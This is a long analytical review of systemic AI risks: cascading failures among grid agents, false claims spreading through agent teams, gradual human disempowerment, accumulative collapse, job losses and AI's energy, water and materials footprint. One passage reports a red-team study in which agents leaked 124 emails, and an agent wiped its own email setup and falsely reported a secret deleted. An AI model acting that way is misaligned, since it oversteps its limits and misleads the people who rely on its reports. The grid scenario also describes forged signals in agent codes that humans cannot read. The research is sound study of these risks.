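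The scenario begins with AI agents making ordinary decisions about when to use electricity. One charges a battery while power is cheap, and another delays a washing machine until solar power is available in the afternoon. No agent has information about the whole grid, so they learn to exchange signals, and because each message uses resources, they develop short codes. This can work well. In a study by Zhang and colleagues that the scenario draws on, agents that sent messages only when needed communicated 30 to 40 percent less, and the voltage stayed at least as stable.

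However, engineers cannot read the codes. The codes also keep changing as the agents learn, so security software has no stable baseline of normal traffic to compare them with. The agents' teamwork may also fail in conditions different from those in which they learned it, and nobody finds this out until conditions change.

Then an attacker works out the code and inserts false signals, or a small malfunction disrupts the code. Agents act on the bad information, and their actions mislead other agents. For example, batteries might start charging when the grid is short of power. Lines overload one after another, and a blackout spreads. The blackout may also take down the communication network that operators need to stop it. Because nobody can read the agents' signals, engineers take longer to find the cause and restore power.

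Darius and colleagues classify these events with a typology of emergent behavior, meaning behavior of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its parts alone. Jochen Fromm devised the typology in 2005, and it sorts such behavior mainly by feedback:

- Type I has no feedback from the whole to its parts. A mechanical watch shows the time because its gears turn, but the time it shows does not affect the gears.
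- Type II has such feedback. The system can settle down if some of the feedback damps changes, but may run away if all of it reinforces them, as in a nuclear chain reaction.
- Type III has many feedback loops, some reinforcing and some damping. It can produce irregular swings, or a sudden reorganization after a shock, like the rise of mammals after the dinosaurs died out.
- Type IV creates entirely new levels of organization, such as life or culture.

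Darius and colleagues set aside Type I as too simple and Type IV as out of reach for present systems. The manipulation in the grid scenario is a runaway process of Type II, since each success weakens the agents' cooperation and makes the next manipulation easier. They classify the final collapse as a harmful reorganization under Type III, which is broad enough to also cover the rise of mammals. An engineer could use the typology to look for reinforcing loops that nothing damps, but they acknowledge that it indicates only the kind of effect to expect, not the specific effect.

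Darius and colleagues constructed this scenario from separate studies and assumed that agents would be present throughout the grid. Most of the steps are plausible on their own, but a blackout requires all of them. If the scenario has six steps, and each has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of about 1.6 percent. The true figures could be much higher or lower.

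The collapse also starts with an attack or a malfunction, so not all the agents are working as designed. It depends on communication failures immediately causing grid failures, and power-flow simulations give mostly reassuring results except in that case.

### Experiments with groups of agents

Researchers have begun to measure how errors spread between agents. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined six widely used software frameworks for building teams of agents. They planted a single false claim, such as a wrong software version number, in a team's messages. They counted an agent as adopting the claim if its output stated or relied on it, but not if the output mentioned the claim but rejected it.

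The claim usually spread to most of the agents. By the end, on average, 100 percent of agents had adopted it where all messages passed through a central agent, 98 percent where agents communicated without a center, 92 percent where they worked in layers, and 82 percent where the layers also had sideways links.

Xie and colleagues model the spread like that of an infectious disease. A false claim initially spreads to more agents if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the chance that one agent passes the claim to another in a round of messages, *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are linked. If every agent reads all the others' messages, *ρ* is the number of agents minus one.

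For teams without a center, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.37 and *δ* at only 0.025. If five such agents all read one another's messages and one starts with the false claim, then in the model an average of 2.5 agents hold it after one round, 3.9 after two and 4.6 after three. Better correction afterward would not be enough. Even if every agent dropped the claim after each round, it would still spread at first, because each agent that held it would already have passed it to an average of about 1.5 others. Checking a claim before an agent relies on it is more effective. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that traces claims through the messages and intervenes when necessary, and it kept the error from taking over in at least 89 percent of runs.

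In a second experiment, by contrast, errors shrank on balance as agents passed answers along a chain. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3 and two older models. Each agent worked on the previous agent's answer. In chains of three, the average score for false statements fell by more than a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last. The handovers also slightly reduced factual consistency and quality.

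The two results are compatible. Jamshidi and colleagues measured the errors that models ordinarily make when answering, which another model has a fair chance of correcting. Xie and colleagues followed one false claim through repeated rounds in which agents reused one another's messages. They, too, found that teams are good at filtering out independent errors. An error can spread, however, when several agents repeat it and the repetition looks like confirmation. Because the researchers planted the false claim, their figures measure how far an error can spread once it has entered a team, but not how often this happens.

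A group of AI agents can also change its behavior abruptly. In an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, which Darius and colleagues discuss, copies of one language model had to agree on names for things. Once a minority using a different name reached a critical size, the whole group adopted that name.

These teams only exchanged text, whereas the six agents in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) had their own email accounts, files, chat channels and permission to run commands on a computer. Four of them ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail. The study reports eleven cases of failure rather than a series of repeated runs. In some, agents passed unsafe practices to one another, fell into loops that wasted computing power, or spread damaging accusations about others. One agent gave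 an outsider a list of 124 emails.

Another outsider asked an agent called Ash to keep a password secret and delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it wiped its own email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The email was still on the provider's server. The light at Three Mile Island misled the operators in much the same way. In a chain of agents, the next one might act on such a report at once, and a person who checked only the reports would find nothing wrong.

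A March 2026 entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, probably refers to this study. The entry doesn't name a paper, but its description matches the study. Its AI-generated text classifies the findings as a "hazard" rather than an "incident" because the harm occurred only in tests.

### Limits and fallbacks

The main objection to drawing conclusions from laboratory agents is that they lack many of the limits and fallbacks of real deployments. Shapira and colleagues placed no restrictions on the tools their agents could use and let them rewrite their own instructions. A company would normally give a payment agent a spending limit and a list of approved recipients, and would have staff who could switch it off and reverse its mistakes. The six agents were also not very autonomous. People started most of their actions,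 and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when their owners had told them to act alone. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what thousands of independent agents would do.

Shapira and colleagues reply that they wanted to find out whether such failures can happen, not how often they do. One example can prove that a weakness exists, while proving safety takes far more evidence. This is true, but many weaknesses never lead to a disaster.

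A better reply is that most limits apply to one agent at a time. Suppose 100,000 homes have batteries that may each draw up to 5 kilowatts. If a price drop makes them all start charging at full power in the same minute, demand jumps by 500 megawatts, roughly the output of a medium-sized power station, even though no battery exceeds its limit. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), AI safety testing has a similar gap, because tests of single agents cannot predict failures that cascade between agents.

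The battery problem is also easy to fix. If each battery waits a random time of up to an hour before it starts charging, demand rises by only about 8 megawatts a minute, which gives operators time to bring other power stations into service. Hammond and colleagues propose similar measures for AI agents, including compulsory pauses, staggered updates and limits on how many agents may interact. Sudden breakdowns of this kind can therefore be avoided, although Perrow's theory might suggest otherwise. But someone has to foresee the problem and have the authority to impose the delay. A grid operator may have that authority over batteries, but nobody may have it over the agents of thousands of separate firms.

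## The view that harm builds up gradually as people lose influence

Some researchers worry more about a gradual decline than about a sudden event that people would notice, such as a blackout or a market crash. In this decline, AI works well, firms and governments rely on it more each year, and people end up with little say over their own society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in detail in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen. Kasirzadeh (2024) describes a different slow route to disaster in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, in which many small harms weaken a society until a shock brings it down.

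### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can neglect them too badly for too long. People can easily overlook how much this need protects them, because it has existed in every society so far.

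If AI does most of the work, institutions will need people less, and people's deliberate control over them will weaken. A strike, for example, has no force against a firm without employees. AI may also help institutions that already gain from harming people, such as makers of addictive products, do so more effectively. Because the economy, culture and the state influence one another, people who lose influence over one can lose it over the others. Eventually people might be unable to affect important decisions or even to secure food and shelter. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

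People now provide most of both supply and demand in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to pay for labor. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to others. AI might be able to do those other tasks too. Firms would have strong reasons to use it, because they can copy a model for the price of computing power but must train each worker separately. They also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Automation could come sooner just because people expect it. If students think AI will soon do accounting, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have to rely on AI sooner.

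Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people can grow richer while losing influence. For example, if the economy grows thirtyfold while people's spending triples, their share of spending falls from, say, 70 percent to 7, and producers have much less reason to care what they want. Disempowerment becomes absolute if people can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

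Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to pass them on. An ideology that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out. If AI systems write, select and summarize most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading anyway. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in other companies' models.

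A government that relies on taxing its people has a financial reason to protect their incomes, and that reason weakens if AI companies pay most of the taxes instead. Suppose people's work and spending provide 80 percent of a government's revenue. A policy that makes them 10 percent poorer then costs the government 8 percent of its revenue. If AI companies come to pay 90 percent of all taxes, the same policy costs it only 1 percent. Human soldiers also sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and automated police and armies would remove that safeguard.

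Kulveit and colleagues compare this future to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison but overstates the case by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments have spent heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power, which looks more like relative than absolute disempowerment. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Income that does not depend on citizens may therefore do less damage in countries that already have strong institutions when the income arrives.

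### How one loss leads to others

The three systems might correct one another. For example, if companies stop needing workers, voters could have the state tax the companies and pay everyone an income.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between systems can also do harm. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same, and each success would give them more money for the next campaign.

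They also point out that a remedy may only move the problem elsewhere. Citizens who live on state payments depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The payments solve the economic problem as long as the state remains responsive to citizens, but they also weaken one of its reasons to be. People also cannot count on one system staying sound while they repair another, because companies, governments and individuals all have reasons to adopt AI.

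Later papers disagree about where the process would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because people's values shape how they vote and what they regulate. As evidence, it claims that social media recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections, but it cites only a 2014 book chapter for this. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) concentrates on governments' attention. In its scenario, governments rush to help industries that are visibly collapsing while nobody deals with the slow decline in people's economic role. This is plausible, since governments often handle emergencies better than slow problems, but the scenario is imagined.

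### Many small harms and a trigger

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" one, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system. In the "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse."

Suppose a society can absorb a shock of size 100, and that accumulated harms destroy 5 percent of its remaining capacity each year. After 13 years it can still absorb a shock of about 51, so a shock of 50 does no lasting damage. A year later it can absorb only about 49, and the same shock makes it collapse. An investigator who looked only at the shock would miss the accumulated harms, which were most of the cause.

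Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with an imagined world in 2040, where fake images and personalized propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

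The two hypotheses differ in where the trouble starts, how it spreads and how it develops. A superintelligence would be a single source of disruption with access to almost every system at once, and nothing would check its growing power. In the accumulative case, many separate AI systems each affect a part of society, such as the news or the job market, and their effects combine. (Researchers who study a "polycrisis", in which several crises worsen one another, describe a similar pattern.)

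Kasirzadeh's argument allows for a modest trigger, but her scenario uses a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents. Such an attack could be catastrophic even for a healthy society, so the scenario does not show how much the earlier harms matter. A blackout of a kind that countries have survived before would illustrate the argument better.

She also considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it does not support her claim that a collapse could be unrecoverable. She responds to critics who find her hypothesis too complex to be useful by arguing that complexity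 is a reason to monitor many sectors for signs of accumulating damage. She does not specify how much damage would be too much.

### Influence and stress

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with who has influence, and Kasirzadeh with how much stress a society can take. A country could do well by one measure and badly by the other. A country governed by AI might keep large reserves of food, electricity and money and recover quickly from every shock, while its citizens cannot change any of its policies. Another country might have fair elections and strong unions but a neglected power grid and banks without reserves.

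The two problems also need different remedies. Spare power lines help a society withstand shocks but do not give its voters more influence. Each problem may still make the other worse. People without influence cannot insist on repairs, and a government in an emergency may hand more decisions to AI because it has no time to consult anyone.

Whether gradual disempowerment is a systemic failure depends on what the system is for. An economy that produces more every year but no longer supplies what people want still works as a means of production, but it has failed if its function is to meet those wants.

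Neither account requires an AI with hostile aims, unlike scenarios in which a power-seeking AI takes over. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a firm might replace its purchasing staff because software is cheaper, a government might automate its army because a rival has done so, and a lonely person might prefer a chatbot because it is always patient. Each AI system can do exactly what its user asked. Kasirzadeh's scenario includes hostile people, such as cybercriminals and makers of biological weapons, but the AI they use need not have hostile aims. Testing each AI system for dangerous goals would therefore not be enough to prevent either outcome.

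### What the labor market shows so far

The economic premise is the easiest to check, because governments and companies regularly count jobs. If AI were already making human work unnecessary on a large scale, one would expect high unemployment, yet the American rate was only 4.0 percent in November 2026. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that the rate fell that month because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, and people who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs, although analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. One economist called the report "awesomely strong" and another called it "shockingly weak". Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink a labor force, so these totals don't show how much of the change is due to AI.

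Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill. It may also include layoffs that had other causes, since a manager may prefer to blame AI rather than weak sales. Wilkins (2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*) doubts that automation is the whole explanation, because there is still little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive.

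Monthly counts of announced job cuts attributed to AI vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks job cuts, counted 38,579 in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Goldman's model, which does not rely on companies' explanations, put the net loss in affected industries at about 11,000 jobs a month as of June. Lichtenberg also reports that construction employment linked to data centers was 319,000 above its normal trend. AI may therefore have added more American jobs than it has removed so far, but construction workers will need other projects once the data centers are finished.

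Young workers seem to have suffered more than the totals suggest. *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) cites an August 2026 Stanford study which found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI was about 19 percent below what it would otherwise have been.

Goldman sees weaker employment mainly in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (2026). It also found that industries that use more AI tend to have higher unemployment and, outside manufacturing, slower job growth. This does not prove that AI is the cause, since those industries may be struggling for other reasons. Lichtenberg also reports that displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, which is often exposed to AI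 as well. Workers aged 35 and older suffer most from this.

These figures support the claim that AI has reduced demand for some kinds of work, but they don't show that the economy as a whole has stopped needing people. They also come from an early stage of adoption, when only 25 percent of American workplaces used AI, according to Goldman. Lichtenberg reported in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (2026) that companies have historically waited for recessions to lay off workers because of automation. A growing economy may therefore hide how many workers companies could do without.

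Good figures would not refute Kulveit and colleagues either. They reproduce a simplified economic model in which wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Workers might therefore prosper until quite late in the process. But if a theory is compatible with both good and bad figures, neither is strong evidence for it. In addition to traditional measures such as labor's share of output, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share, separately from labor and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make.

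Employment is also an imperfect measure of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If the people in these teams mostly accept the AI's suggestions, the values behind important work could change while everyone keeps their job. For example, a loan officer who approves every AI recommendation is still employed, but may have less influence over who gets a mortgage than a retired person who votes.

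### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating people as onlookers and giving technology too large a role in driving history. They describe feedback that makes the harm worse but neglect feedback that would limit it. Including this limiting feedback can change the outcome. In the example of the society that loses 5 percent of its capacity each year, if people also restore 3 points annually, the decline levels off at 60, and a shock of 50 never brings the society down.

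Jedlička describes several ways people could change the outcome. They react to what they believe is happening, as when depositors ruin a sound bank because they think it is about to fail. By the same reasoning, layoffs can provoke a political reaction if voters blame AI for them, even if AI was not the cause.

Beliefs can then lead to organized action. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike, and film and television writers have demanded rules on its use. Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on AI, and people who have lost jobs or freedom because of it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize than earlier workers.

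Institutions can also send development in different directions. Early choices are often hard to reverse. Britain settled a dispute over the width of its railway tracks by law in 1846, and decisions about whether companies release their models openly could have similarly lasting effects. Institutions also differ between countries. The European Union strongly protects workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States regulates AI more lightly. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", a phrase used by Kulveit and colleagues.

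His last set of mechanisms is psychological. People may become attached to AI companions and defend them politically, or they may feel that AI limits their freedom and rebel.

Jedlička concludes that society could change abruptly simply because people expect it to, before AI reaches any technical threshold. He calls this a "social singularity", after the "technological singularity", a supposed point at which AI progress transforms everything. A widely believed warning could then prevent the outcome it predicts, for example by causing a backlash that halts AI development.

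The critique is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path includes temporary recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at length why checks and balances might fail and how people could strengthen them. Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also speed up disempowerment. Attachment to AI companions would make people less willing to restrict them, and hard-to-reverse choices can just as easily preserve a bad arrangement. He concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before anything interrupted it, and that a failed uprising could strengthen those in power.

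The best reply to Jedlička is that people lose bargaining power as institutions stop needing them. Writers can win concessions through a strike because studios need scripts, but they could not if AI wrote scripts that audiences liked as much. Resistance therefore has to succeed while institutions still need people, and after that it may fail even if most of the population supports it. The Luddites resisted early and still lost, although later workers gained a great deal through unions and the vote. Differences between countries may not help much either if those that keep people in charge fall behind economically or militarily, though how far behind they would fall is unknown. Jedlička has good reason to reject the idea that people would lose influence smoothly and without opposition, but he does not establish that the opposition would win.

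### What owners and voters would keep

Another objection is that people will still own the AI companies and be able to vote. If AI systems do what their owners want, they can invest people's money for them, as pension funds do now. Voters can tax the profits and share them out. People would stop working without losing control, much as wealthy retirees do. This objection would hold even if AI did all the work.

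Kulveit and colleagues reply that formal power can outlast real power. Politicians might still pass laws but rely on AI systems to propose them, write them and explain what existing law requires. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, although the king no longer decides what they are. The comparison has limits, because history is better evidence that titles survive a loss of power than that rulers fail to see the loss coming. English kings did not lose their power unnoticed, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

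*corporate disenfranchisement* (2026) argues that ordinary shareholders already have much less influence than their formal rights suggest, because those in charge use procedures that discourage them from participating. The paper blames powerful people rather than AI, but AI could widen this gap if it made decisions faster than shareholders could review them. An owner who insisted on reviewing every decision would risk losing business to competitors who did not.

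Ownership may not last either, because owning the economy's most valuable assets today does not guarantee a share in the ones that become valuable later. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. People could ask AI advisers to move their money into new companies, but this works only if those companies accept outside investors. For the many people who own very little, the objection depends almost entirely on the state, and a person who lives on government payments has less to fall back on than a worker who loses their savings but can still earn a wage.

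Much of the disagreement is about whom the AI systems would serve. If everyone had a capable and honest AI adviser, people could learn early that they were losing influence and agree on what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI could instead follow the immediate goals of companies and governments. For example, a tax agency's AI might collect revenue exactly as instructed and still make it harder for citizens to challenge their tax bills.

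The objection is stronger against absolute disempowerment than against relative disempowerment, because even a small share of a vastly richer economy could feed and house everyone. It also makes permanence harder to establish. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Citizens have such a way if they can still replace their government, and a government has one if it can still run its essential services without a particular AI system. They could lose it without any change in the law if nobody still knew how to do the work.

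## The view that AI will strain resources and ecosystems

Even if people keep full control of AI, it could still wear down the natural and industrial systems they depend on. AI's direct footprint includes the electricity, water, metals and chips its computers need, and the waste those computers eventually become. AI can also do indirect harm by changing other industries, for example when it helps a company find more oil, or when the same software advises thousands of farmers to plant the same crop. The indirect harm may be larger, but it is much harder to measure.

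### Electricity

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026). The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts world consumption that year at 28,600 TWh. Data centers therefore used about 1.7 percent of the world's electricity, although another IEA page gives 1.5 percent.

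In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers would use about 1,000 TWh of electricity by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). That would be about 3 percent of the 33,600 TWh the agency forecasts for the world (Down To Earth, *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*). Data centers also handle email, video and other services, but AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase (Asianet Newsable, *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*, 2026).

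Three percent would not endanger the world's electricity supply, but data centers are concentrated in a few places. In the United States, they are on course to account for almost half of the growth in demand, according to the IEA. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reports on 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts. If those sites ran at full power all year, they would use 438 TWh, nearly as much as every data center in the world used in 2025. (Data centers can also destabilize a grid by disconnecting suddenly, which has little to do with their yearly total.)

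The IEA projects that carbon dioxide emissions from data centers will rise by 70 percent by 2030. Their electricity use would double, so each unit of electricity would cause about 15 percent less carbon dioxide than now. Kitson reports that natural gas would supply around 60 percent of data centers' electricity in the United States and coal nearly half in China, while renewable sources would supply around 70 percent in the European Union. Earlier in 2026, the IEA projected that data centers would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 percent of the electricity sector's total.

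### Water, metals and waste

Water figures are much less reliable. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), an assessment by researchers at the German Informatics Society, collects the main estimates. Google reports that a typical text prompt to its Gemini app uses 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops. The French company Mistral reports 45 milliliters for an answer of roughly a page, over 170 times as much. Google counted only the water that cools its data centers, while Mistral also counted indirect uses.

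In 2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. That many prompts would use 650,000 liters of water at Google's rate, or about 113 million liters at Mistral's. A single large chip factory can use 38 million liters a day, so the prompts might need about 2 percent as much water as one factory or three times as much, depending on whose figure one uses.

Company totals are more reliable, though they are older and not specific to AI. Microsoft withdrew about 6.4 million cubic meters of water in 2022, 34 percent more than in 2021. TSMC, the largest chip manufacturer, withdrew 105 million cubic meters in 2022 and discharged about two thirds of that as wastewater.

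Even an accurate global total of AI's water use would not show whether AI endangers a particular river. Suppose a river carries 100 units of water in a normal year and 80 in a drought, and its fish need 60. Farms and towns take 15 units. If a new data center takes another 10, a normal year still leaves 75 units, which is enough for the fish. In a drought, the river would have 65 units without the data center but only 55 with it, so the fish would die. The data center makes the river less resilient to drought, and people may not notice until a drought occurs.

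The damage from producing metals is also local, with most of it occurring near mines and refineries. An ordinary server weighs about 16 kilograms, mostly iron and its alloys, but also 1.4 kilograms of aluminum, a kilogram of copper and about a gram of gold. AI servers need more copper and aluminum, partly because they draw more current and give off more heat, but their makers keep the exact designs secret. Tin mining has damaged coral reefs around the Indonesian islands of Bangka Belitung. In 2010 a reservoir of caustic waste from aluminum production failed at Ajka in Hungary, with lasting effects on health and the environment.

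Schön and colleagues cite an estimate that the growth of data centers between 2023 and 2030 may add 4.2 million tons of electronic waste. Spread over seven years, this is about 1 percent of the 62 million tons the world already produces annually. However, less than a quarter of the world's electronic waste is officially collected and recycled, and recyclers often recover the bulk metals but not the rarer ones, whose mining does a lot of damage.

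### The memory-chip shortage

In 2026 AI began to crowd out other uses of memory chips. Phones, laptops and AI servers all need memory, and manufacturers cannot build new factories quickly. The IEA reported a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that AI chips require, and expected it to last until at least the end of 2027.

By December, supply agreements and AI orders had taken up about half of the world's memory capacity, according to the market research firm IDC. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) cites IDC's forecasts that the average smartphone price will rise by about 29 percent, and that shipments of phones and PCs will each fall by about 14 percent in 2026. IDC also expects manufacturers to ship 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025.

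The last figure overstates the problem, because some phones will just move into a higher price bracket. A 29 percent increase, for example, would raise the price of a $170 phone to $219. But someone with $180 to spend could no longer buy it.

This is a shortage and not yet a systemic failure. Old phones still work, and high prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. But AI companies can outbid phone makers, partly with borrowed money, so people who never use AI are paying for its growth. Something similar may be happening with gas turbines, which power stations everywhere need. Orders rose by 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA describes a supply crunch.

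### Three levels of environmental risk

Schön and colleagues are more worried about AI's indirect effects. They define systemic environmental risks as large-scale harms to the climate, biodiversity, fresh water and other natural systems that come more from AI's role in the rest of the economy than from its own use of resources. They trace these harms through three levels.

The first level consists of structural conditions, the circumstances in which companies develop and use AI. The assessment names four: a few firms hold most of the power, regulation is weak, markets reward growth, and outsiders cannot see how the systems work. The second level consists of seven amplification mechanisms, which turn these conditions into environmental harm. They include rebound effects, investments that are hard to reverse, and software that optimizes only one goal. The third level consists of the impacts,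 such as pollution, the loss of local knowledge, and ecosystems or food supplies that recover less easily from shocks. Impacts can strengthen the conditions that led to them. For example, a region that has lost its own farming knowledge depends more on the firms that sell it AI.

The assessment's case study of oil and gas describes structural conditions that show how the levels connect. Oil companies invest in AI mainly to produce more, and Microsoft has many contracts with them. One of the experts interviewed said that technology companies' climate pledges usually leave out the emissions that such contracts make possible. In India, a central agency holds the geological data, which makes independent research difficult.

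AI can make extraction cheaper. India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used it to choose three drilling sites, and all three wells were productive. Suppose a field would cost $60 a barrel to develop while oil sells for $55, so nobody drills. If AI lowers the cost to $50, a company will drill, and once it has paid for wells and pipelines, it has reason to keep using them for decades. The software may also select sites based only on their oil, without accounting for the forest above it.

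Data centers can strengthen this process by buying the gas. One interviewee had noticed that some data centers wanted their own gas connections. The IEA confirms the trend and estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. But developers had started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of the American projects.

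Among the impacts, the experts mentioned communities being relocated, logging to reach new sites, and leaks. The largest impact would be on the whole energy system, if cheaper oil and gas delay the move to cleaner sources.

Each step is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The assessment relies on six interviews, two for each of its three case studies, and Schön and colleagues describe them as illustrations rather than evidence of how common the problems are. One author selected the literature, all of it in English. One of the two oil experts said it was hard to find out what companies really do with AI. The three successful wells prove little unless compared with the success rate of drilling without AI. Both experts also acknowledged benefits such as finding methane leaks, but nobody weighed these against the extra oil.

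The assessment also deliberately focuses on harm, and all the feedback loops it describes make matters worse. Real economies also have feedback that slows growth. For example, the IEA now considers the fastest near-term growth in data centers' electricity use less likely than before because of shortages of chips, power equipment and grid connections.

### Rebound effects

A rebound effect is extra use that follows a gain in efficiency and cancels some or all of the saving. The economist William Jevons described it in 1865, after more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal.

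Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI tasks a day at 10 watt-hours each, using 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity in total. A new model halves the energy per task to 5 watt-hours, but the company now runs 3,000 tasks a day, so its daily electricity use rises by half, to 15 kWh.

How much of the increase is due to rebound depends on how many tasks the company would have run with the old model. If it would have stayed at 1,000, the efficiency gain backfired. If it would have run 3,000 anyway, there was no rebound, and the new model halved the electricity needed for those tasks.

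| Tasks a day with the old model | Energy with the old model | Saving if use did not respond | Actual saving | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 kWh | 5 kWh | −5 kWh | 200 percent |
| 2,000 | 20 kWh | 10 kWh | 5 kWh | 50 percent |
| 3,000 | 30 kWh | 15 kWh | 15 kWh | None |

According to the IEA, AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025, even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If energy per task fell to a tenth, those data centers must have done about 15 times as much work. Major AI providers reported three times as many users, so each user would account for about five times as much work as before. This calculation is rough because data centers also train models, but it fits the IEA's observation that people are turning to more demanding uses.

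The IEA says that video generation, reasoning and agents' tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. Google estimates that a typical text prompt uses 0.24 watt-hours, so a person who sends 50 a day uses 12 watt-hours. If an agent's task takes 1,000 times as much energy as a prompt, a programmer who leaves 20 agents running overnight, each on one task, uses 4,800 watt-hours, or 400 times as much as that person uses in a day.

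Rebound is probably more likely with agents than with chatbots, because chatbot use is limited by how many questions people have and how much time they have to read the answers. Agents can work unsupervised for hours, so the main limit on their use is cost. A firm will not pay $5 in computing costs for a check that saves it $2, but if the cost falls to $1, it may have an agent run the check thousands of times a day.

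The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year...* (2026) that the total capacity of all AI chips sold to date to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Much of this growth came from newer chips, which do more work with the same electricity, and Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. The figure also measures how much work agents could do, not how much they actually do. Some of the demand for agents has come from their better abilities rather than lower costs, and that part would not be rebound.

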